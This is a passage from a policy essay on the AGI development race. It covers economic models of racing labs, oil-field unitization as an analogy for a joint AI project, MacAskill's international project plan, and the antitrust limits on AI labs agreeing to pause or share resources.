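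A worse catastrophe would not change this. If it cost each developer 1,000, the winner could expect −560 and the loser −600, so winning would still be better by 40. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this a cancellation effect: the shared loss is in every player's payoff, so it drops out when a player compares going first with waiting. Sharing the prize, however, would shrink the gap from 40 to 8 if the winner kept 60 percent. Tan finds that enough sharing removes the incentive to deploy AGI at a negative expected value, as does making a developer privately liable for twice the cost of the catastrophe. It is hard to see, though, who would collect the money after the worst disasters.

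The cancellation is complete only if the risk is the same whoever goes first. In the example of the two labs with a prize of 100, a lab could lower the risk by being careful, so a larger disaster would give it more reason to be careful.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects such a race. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom if AGI arrives. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

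In their model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they expect a loss and race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

Whether extra resources make the race safer also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more money or chips always brings AGI forward. This can also make it safer when there are few firms, because they spend more on safety as well as speed, but it makes it more dangerous when there are many. Restricting chips could therefore backfire in a small industry, and merging firms and then funding them generously could be safer than doing either alone. The three economists also see a case for a cautious public project that competes with the private firms, since its caution could encourage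 them to slow down.

In an earlier solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn reached a different result about the number of firms. In his model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. All the players end up choosing the same level of restriction, which depends on the player that values winning most. A single developer would be the safest, but two can be the most dangerous number. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less to gain from taking a risk.

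In Polborn's formula, the gain from a little more recklessness is proportional to (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of players. This is 0.16 for five players and 0.25 for two, so merging five developers into two would raise the gain by more than half. The loss from a catastrophe also grows, because each of two players has a better chance of winning the prize that the catastrophe would destroy. With both effects included, two is the worst number if players value winning less than they fear catastrophe, but three or more can be worse if they value winning much more.

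The two results differ partly because developers give up nothing by being reckless in the 2025 model, whereas speed uses up scarce resources in the 2026 one. The 2026 assumption seems closer to the real industry, where safety teams and training runs compete for the same chips. In both models, a partial merger may do less good than a complete one, and in the 2025 model it can do harm. An American project facing a Chinese one would be a partial merger, because two competitors would remain.

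### How much merging adds to sharing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to separating the two functions of a unit. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs that slow down give safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. Competing labs go too fast both because they want to win a commercial prize and because each counts only part of the danger that its own speed creates for all of them.

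An equal split of the prize would remove the first reason. A rule that set the same pace for every lab would remove both. A single operator that maximised the members' joint profit would in principle choose that pace too.

| Three labs | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, prize does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
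| Common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

Sharing the prize thus accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk reduction, and a common pace adds only 6. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, sharing cuts it to about 10 percent and a common pace cuts it further, to about 4. Sharing then accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction instead of nine-tenths.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. His slow labs put less than 1 percent into research, which no investor would accept for four or five years. If the common rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47 percent. He also doesn't count the money labs earn from customers during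 the period.

One careful lab can't achieve much alone in this model. If it slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut the share of their compute they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm would slow the rest, but Gan's result suggests that the effect could be modest.

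Safety rules that don't limit speed have a similar weakness. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing oneself. If such audits led every lab in Gan's model to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to 54 percent, because the labs would respond to the extra protection by racing harder. If the labs also kept to a common pace, the risk would be 4 percent.

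Rivals can sometimes pause without a contract. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the firms are level with each other and only slightly ahead of what is safe, both pause. If they are far ahead of what is safe, both race, presumably because safety knowledge would take too long to catch up. In this model, a joint project would be least necessary early on and most necessary later, when it would also be hardest to negotiate.

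### Would one project be slower?

Unitizing an oil field ends the rush to pump, and the oil left in the ground can be extracted later. But an AI project that pools its members' chips and discoveries could reach dangerous models sooner than they would separately.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) formalizes the objection that labs sharing data, compute and discoveries would reach deployment earlier, leaving less time for safety research. In its model, the share of the danger that remains after τ years of research is e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of safety learning. If λ is 0.5, four years of research leave 14 percent of the danger and three years leave 22 percent, so cooperation that brought deployment forward by a year would raise the expected damage by about 65 percent. The paper proposes a fee that makes the labs pay for the added expected damage.

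Pooling compute could save about six months. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five leading developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest user among them. In Gan's equations, that increase would shorten the 18-month period to about 12 months if the project put the same proportion of its compute into research. Ten times the compute, the upper figure in MacAskill's plan for Forethought, would shorten it to about 8 months. Sharing the members' discoveries might save more time, though making decisions by committee might lose some of it.

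MacAskill would use the resulting lead to pause. If the nearest rival still needed 18 months, the project would have 6 to 10 months to spare and could use them when they would help most. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the increase in capability, which takes only the last 3 of the 18 months. A project that reached the halfway point early and then paused could do far more safety work before the more dangerous half and still finish no later than the racing labs would have.

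If the project didn't stop, it would reach the most dangerous models with less safety knowledge than the racing labs would have had. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on what the project's leaders do with their lead, and a plan that funds larger training runs speeds them up before any pause. He also wants to start fairly soon, because he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments would struggle to pay for one ten times larger. Members of an oil unit are less tempted to rush, since pumping too fast damages their own reservoir.

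A treaty could fix the length of the pauses before anyone funds the larger runs, rather than after. The members would still have to resist changing those terms when the project was ahead and the next model looked profitable.

### The debate over one Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposed centralisation, a little over a year before Forethought published MacAskill's plan. The paper's main concern was that a single project would concentrate power. It also questioned whether merging would reduce the other dangers by much.

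Companies in the West would race each other less if they merged, although teams inside the project might still compete. But competition can also improve safety. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Governments could regulate the worst effects of the race while the companies stay separate, which Forethought considered quite feasible in 2024. The voluntary accord of September 2026 is some evidence against that optimism, at least on speed.

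The effect on China is harder to predict. A larger American lead would give the United States more room to slow down, but China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American project might also become slower and less inventive. Politicians who had created it to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause while it was ahead. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests on the basis of a model that countries' incentives will continue to favour faster development of AGI. That makes a strong Chinese response more likely, but it doesn't show which side would speed up more.

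Security has a similar trade-off. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and its larger staff and additional buildings might give thieves more ways in. Suppose three separate projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of having a model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then about 27 percent. A single project would be more secure if its own chance stayed below that, even if it attracted much more determined attacks. However, the government could also impose strict security on all three projects. If that cut each project's chance to 3 percent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 9 percent.

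Forethought called its verdict very uncertain and listed ways it could be wrong. For example, China might lack the chips to speed up, regulators might fail to restrain several companies, or AI takeover might be more likely than Forethought's researchers thought. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 percent. If one accepts Gan's starting figure of 75 percent, slowing the race could easily justify a considerable risk of abused power, but merging can lower the chance of catastrophe by at most 5 points, and probably fewer, for someone who starts at 5 percent.

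Forethought's researchers cared less about the number of projects than about how well they were designed. They suggest a central project that only trains the basic models and tests their safety. Private companies would then adapt slightly weaker versions and compete to sell them, much as each member of an oil unit sells its own oil. Another option they suggest is to keep several developers but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That would control the most dangerous steps without a merger, if the body could refuse approval.

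### Sharing without merging

Developers could also share profits by owning stakes in each other. Suppose each of the two labs in the first example gives the other a claim on 20 percent of its profits. The winner then keeps 80 percent of the prize, and cutting corners is still worth 47.6, against 45 for being careful. They would have to exchange claims on about 35 percent before being careful was worth more. Few boards would agree to give a competitor more than a third of their profits, and the contract would only work if neither lab could later sell its claim.

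A one-way stake does less to reduce the danger. Google owns some of Anthropic's shares, which gives Google a reason to mind less if Anthropic wins but gives Anthropic no reason to mind less if Google wins. In the example, a lab would need a claim on about 55 percent of its rival's profits before it stopped cutting corners, and the rival, with no claim in return, would carry on as before.

The same figure applies to the people who run the labs. A chief executive with $1 billion of shares in one lab would need about $550 million of shares in the other before they gained more from caution than from cutting corners. Boards could pay managers partly in rivals' shares, but at present large shareholdings are meant to make managers fight harder for their own company. An investor who owns equal parts of both labs already prefers caution, because the two are worth 90 together if both are careful and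 85 if one cuts corners, but the managers decide how fast the labs move.

Competition law could be an obstacle too. Gan notes that American officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research ventures against the harm to competition. A contract that split profits between rivals without any joint research might be harder to defend. Early oil units faced a similar problem because they looked like cartels to Texas prosecutors.

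Developers could share their discoveries instead of their profits. If every lab in Gan's model immediately published its findings on AI capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This would achieve as much as a common rule, without a merger or an exchange of shares. But publication would have to be complete and immediate, since a lab that published six months late would keep a six-month lead. The findings would also reach developers in countries outside the agreement.

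In 2026 OpenAI proposed a 5 percent public stake, which would give the public some of the gains from AI but barely affect the race. If every lab in the example handed 5 percent of its winnings to the public, cutting corners would be worth 48.5 and being careful 42.8. Both figures fall by the same proportion, so cutting corners remains the better choice. Even if the 5 percent went to the losing lab, cutting corners would still be worth more than being careful, at 50.2 against 45.

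Bova and colleagues' formula allows for labs that value what the public receives. If they do, a 5 percent pledge reduces the enmity between them by at most 5 percent. For five fully hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the risk in the 2013 model falls from 80 to 79 percent.

A public fund that held 5 percent of every developer would at least have no reason to favour one over another, and it would want the whole industry to avoid a disaster. If its shares carried votes, it could vote for a slower pace at each company's annual meeting, but the owners of the other 95 percent could outvote it.

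## Would rivals join, and what happens to those who stay out?

A merger or a profit-sharing contract restrains only the developers that sign it. Oil companies had the same problem whenever a unit covered only part of a reservoir, because oil and gas moved across its boundary. If the members pumped slowly to preserve pressure, a neighbor outside the unit could pump fast and collect some of the oil they had left in the ground.

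An outsider also benefits from what the members spend. Suppose a unit covers most of a field and pays 10 to inject gas, which yields extra oil worth 20. If a third of that oil flows to an outsider's wells, the members receive 13.3 and clear 3.3 after costs, while the outsider receives 6.7 and pays nothing. If half of it flows to the outsider, the members only break even and have no reason to inject. If everyone had joined the unit, the owners would have cleared 10 together.

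Outsiders can also obstruct a unit. Williams (1952), in *Conservation of Oil and Gas*, describes a landowner who had not joined a unit and stopped the company leasing his land from using a well there for injection. The court sided with him even though the company proved that the injection would increase output from his own land.

Those who stayed out could also lose money. Another landowner turned down a fair offer to join a scheme that pumped dry gas underground to push out wet gas, which contains valuable liquids. The scheme drove the wet gas out from under his land, and a court held that he had no grounds for complaint. On the McKamie-Patton field in Arkansas, some 96 percent of the operators and royalty owners apparently approved of a unit. The state's supreme court ruled in 1950 that the regulator could not force the rest to join. But the court limited the holdouts' royalties to their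 fair share of the pool, however much oil came from wells on their land, so they could no longer profit from draining their neighbours.

Many oil states go further and let the regulator order everyone into the unit on the same terms once owners of a set percentage of the field agree to a plan. In Oklahoma the threshold has been 63 percent since 1951, and the companies holding the leases and the royalty owners must each reach it. No authority has such power over all frontier developers worldwide. If a national law created it for the five leading American developers and counted votes by the compute each used in December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have almost three-quarters of the votes. They could force Meta and SpaceXAI to join, but the law would not reach a developer in China.

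### MacAskill's terms for outsiders

The plan MacAskill wrote for Forethought uses rewards and penalties, whereas an oil-producing state would compel holdouts to join. Members of his "Intelsat for AGI" would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries could either stop frontier training too and be "in good standing", or continue and lose all AI-related trade with the members.

| | Members | Non-members in good standing | Other countries |
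|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^27 operations | With the project's permission | With the project's permission | No promise to stop |
| Profits | In proportion to investment | Part of a free 10% of the equity | None |
| Advanced AI chips | May buy them | Not promised | Suppliers asked to refuse |
| The project's models | Access | Cheap but restricted access | None |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | None |
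| Pledge not to use AI against their sovereignty | Yes | Yes | None |

As an exception to the ban, a member could let a company train a very large model if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining a serious ability to automate AI research. For example, a company might get permission to train a large weather model, but not a model that writes and tests new training methods.

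Whether these terms work depends on what a country expects from carrying on alone. Suppose that winning the race would be worth 100 to it and good standing 10, and that losing the race while cut off from trade would cost it 20. If p is its chance of winning, it does better to keep training when

100 × p − 20 × (1 − p) > 10

which means when p is above 25 percent. If the trade ban cost it 50 instead of 20, it would need a chance above 40 percent. The terms should therefore persuade most countries easily, since most have no chance of winning, but they are weakest against the one or two rivals that matter most.

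Each country would also estimate its own chance of winning. If three rivals each put theirs at 45 percent, they could not all be right, but all three would keep training despite the heavier penalty. Oil companies that overrated their prospects in the drilling race were equally hard to satisfy.

The trade ban would also be expensive for members. As AI spreads through the economy, more trade becomes AI-related, so cutting off a large country would hurt that country more, but it would also cost members a growing share of their own exports. A ban on chips alone would be narrower and probably easier to maintain, because only a few countries make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

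A company that thinks it can win alone has fewer options than a country, because the ban would apply to it at home if its government joined. It could bid to become the project's contractor, lobby its government to stay out, or move to a country outside the treaty, where it might struggle to get chips. Lobbying looks most promising for an American company, since the project could hardly start without the United States. The companies with the strongest models would have the most reason to lobby, much as the owners of the best oil leases had the most reason to refuse a unit.

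### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their model weights, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have copied them. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model, or train it further, without asking its developer. This weakens MacAskill's terms. A country cut off from the project's models could still use published ones, so losing access would hurt it less. The restricted access that a country gets for good standing would also be less valuable if a free model were nearly as good.

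The project would control only its own publications. Under the draft treaty, releasing a model's weights would require two-thirds of the votes. A developer elsewhere could publish any model trained with fewer than 10^27 operations and stay within the rules. If a developer could build a leading model with a tenth of that compute, the limit wouldn't affect it. Better training methods would weaken this limit over time, as they would weaken MAGIC's. The plan lets the project lower the limit, but some of the developers affected might be in countries that had agreed only to the old one.

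Oil law has no close equivalent to a developer that publishes a strong model. An outsider on an oil field takes some of the members' oil for itself, whereas a published model gives everyone a way around the agreement, and its developer may earn little from releasing it. The project could try to stay so far ahead that published models don't matter. It would then have less room to pause, because pausing would let outsiders narrow its lead.

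### Would the United States and China join?

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to join. Other countries would share the costs, and their researchers might be more willing to help. American companies would get advanced chips first, and TSMC and ASML might expand production if governments guaranteed them buyers. Allies could also make threats, such as supplying China instead or barring their citizens from American AI projects. He also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, which some countries might consider if they thought an American AGI would leave them powerless.

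The cost-sharing is less attractive to the United States than it sounds. The country would pay about 58 percent of the costs for 52 percent of the returns, so it would invest less, on slightly worse terms, than if it built alone. American developers have also raised huge sums from private investors, so their government may see little need for foreign money. The more valuable part of the offer is a secure supply of chips and a legal monopoly that the United States would mostly control.

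How tempting this looks to American leaders depends on what they expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they will mainly compare costs. If they expect AI to improve itself explosively within a year or so, they might accept much larger concessions, and the allies' threats would be easier to believe. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to occur. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 President Trump called warnings about AI's risks "hoaxes", so his administration is not close to either of these views.

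The plan encourages China to join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. He also leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese participation more likely. This is a drawback because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a ban on supplying outsiders would depend heavily on Taiwan's cooperation. Taiwan could apply to join later under the name Chinese Taipei.

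China's main reason to accept would be to avoid a worse outcome. If it expects the United States to reach AGI first, it might prefer profits, chips and a pledge about its sovereignty to being shut out altogether. If it stopped training without joining, it would get roughly 1 percent of the equity for free, based on its share of the world's population. Joining would let it buy much more.

China could not buy a veto. The nine founders would hold 67 percent of the equity, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. If all nine agreed, they could outvote China even if it bought all of the 23 percent on sale. All the project's data centres would also be on the founders' territory. Confirming that a country is in good standing would be a major decision, so the United States could refuse to confirm China's standing even if China had kept every promise.

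China would also find it hard to reverse its decision. A company that joins an oil unit normally keeps its lease and could drill again if the unit broke up. A country that stopped training frontier models for five years would be years behind when it started again, and the members might have AGI by then. If they did, China would most need the pledge not to use AI against its sovereignty, but nobody could enforce it.

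MacAskill accepts that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. He still prefers his own plan because he thinks a UN project would be less feasible and too easy for the Security Council to block. He may be right, but without China, his project would resemble a partly unitized oil field whose strongest neighbor had stayed out.

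China might still accept a more limited agreement, under which neither country would develop AI above a certain level of capability. Neither would have to hand models, staff or votes to the other, or trust an operator that the other controlled. The agreement would be closer to a production quota than to a unit, and it would still need inspection.

### Antitrust on the oil field

Even if all American developers wanted to join, competition law might stop them. Oil companies had the same worry, and one federal case nearly settled how far rivals could cooperate in running a field.

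In June 1947 the Justice Department sued about fifteen companies and eighteen individuals over the Cotton Valley field in Louisiana, alleging that they had conspired to restrain and monopolise trade in the field's products (Judge Dawkins, *United States v. Cotton Valley Operators Committee*, 1948). Williams knew of no earlier federal antitrust action against a unit.

The government objected to the companies jointly processing and refining what they produced and selling it through selected channels. When it announced the suit, it said it was not attacking them for producing wet gas together or for pumping gas back underground to keep up the pressure. Louisiana's conservation commissioner had approved the unit, but according to the complaint, his approval covered only the unit operation and the injection.

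The companies' side also argued that if joint processing lowered costs, the field could stay profitable for longer, and the owners would recover hundreds of thousands of barrels that they would otherwise abandon. This is a reasonable argument for sharing a plant, but it doesn't explain why the companies would also need to sell together.

No court decided who was right. The defendants asked for documents, including Federal Bureau of Investigation reports, and the government refused to let even the judge inspect them first. The judge dismissed the case for that reason in July 1949, in a later ruling in *United States v. Cotton Valley Operators Committee* (Dawkins, 1949). The U.S. Supreme Court divided equally, which left the dismissal in place (*U.S. v. Cotton Valley Operators Committee*, 1950). Justice Tom Clark took no part, having been attorney general when the government sued.

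The case therefore shows where prosecutors drew the line, but it is not a precedent for joint operation. Williams thought a unit formed only to conserve oil would probably be lawful, but one that also fixed prices, set up a common sales agency or divided the profits from joint refining would be at risk. Most units avoid this risk by giving each owner its share of the oil to sell separately.

By 1951, 22 states had laws permitting voluntary agreements for injection and similar work, and these laws typically exempted the agreements from state antitrust law. The West Virginia Legislature's *Validity of unit agreements* still contains such an exemption, but a state cannot simply waive federal law.

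Some of the fear of antitrust law may have been a bargaining tactic. Robert Hardwicke, a lawyer whom Williams considered no enemy of the industry, thought the law allowed units that were reasonably necessary to prevent waste. He suspected that an operator who cited antitrust law might be "merely playing poker". Critics of the AI companies have made a similar accusation.

### What AI developers may lawfully agree

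Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements under the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2025), is the most detailed study of how this applies to AI. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most kinds of safety cooperation, but that the cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit may still deter companies. The table follows his analysis except in the last two rows, which apply the same principles to a joint AI project.

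| What the developers do | Likely position under American law | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Test each other's models, report accidents | Probably lawful | Official guidance |
| Pool chips or build models for safety research | Probably lawful | Notice under the 1993 research law |
| Pause separately, without any agreement | Little risk | Nothing needed |
| Pause when a common auditor says so | Uncertain | Guidance or a review letter |
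| Promise each other to pause | May be illegal outright | A change in the law |
| Merge their AI businesses | Merger review | Clearance, or an act of Congress |
| Ban everyone else from frontier training | Beyond any private contract | An act of Congress |

A pause is the hardest case because the terms that make it effective also make it look like a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would all help prove that the companies had agreed to limit output. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but Felstead suggests that its lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing a pause agreement.

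A shared auditor might reduce the legal risk. Each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor and promise to stop if any developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities. The developers would make no direct promises to each other, but one company's failure would still hold back another company's products, so a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement among the developers.

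Safety might not be an acceptable defence either. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might treat AI differently because the possible harm is much larger and falls mostly on people who never dealt with the companies, but the companies can't count on that.

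The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own without violating Section 1, because a company acting alone has made no agreement. But it would need the rival's consent to assist it, and the two would then have an agreement to remove one competitor from the market. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, says only that this could be unlawful, because its legality would depend on the details of the deal.

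Pooling resources is easier to defend. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses, instead of the triple damages antitrust law normally imposes. But the protection excludes agreements about how the members market their products and, by Felstead's reading, limits on output. Congress drew much the same line between joint production and joint sales as the Justice Department had at Cotton Valley.

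A joint AI project would be easiest to defend legally as a research venture that lets its members build better models than they could alone. If its purpose were to build models more slowly, it would look more like an output restriction. The law therefore favours pooling that speeds up development over pooling that slows it down, and a project that did both, as MacAskill wants, would have to explain the pauses.

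A full merger would also fall under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bars mergers that may substantially reduce competition. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and competition authorities abroad would review it. Even if neither U.S. agency sued, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could. A merger of three of the five leading developers would be very hard to get through ordinary merger review.

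The two agencies' 2000 guidelines for collaborations among competitors included a safety zone for joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Two of the five leading American developers could perhaps have worked together within that zone, but three could not. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents had asked for protection for AI safety work.

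Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how it would respond to a particular plan. The surest remedy would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A treaty ban on training outside the joint project, enacted in national law, would have the same effect and would also bind developers that did not want to join.

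### Cooperation in late 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We must pace the frontier", which took up the theme of the employees' July petition. He warned of catastrophe if development continued unchecked and called on the industry to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported him. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the American government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, through a standards body or antitrust waivers.

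Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a common body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay was published. The idea came from Hassabis's July proposal for an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release.

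By late September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed reports that the authority would set standards for testing models and reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

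The antitrust reaction to a waiver was mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because each could protect them from new competitors. But Ferguson opposed the withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines in 2024, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question.

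Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but small oil producers had the same concern about rules written by large ones. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) dismissed the request for an exemption as "a ruse".

The companies disagreed about whether they needed a waiver. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, did not expect to need one, and pointed out that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive safety information. He and Amodei may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Sharing test results is probably lawful now, but a joint slowdown may not be.

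Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would give AI developers antitrust protection for some cooperation on safety and security. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in September that passing anything on AI soon would be "challenging".

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which contains the anonymous views of a group of antitrust experts on a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation to any agreement among the companies, arguing that the main developers had shown that their incentives did not favour safety.

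The talks cover testing and disclosure, but not ownership, participation shares or a common operator. Each company would still train its own models, keep its own profits and decide what to build, within whatever standards it accepted.

The planned body would also have little power over outsiders. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. But the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to that organisation, which a federal agency supervises. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked the new body's standards could decline to join.
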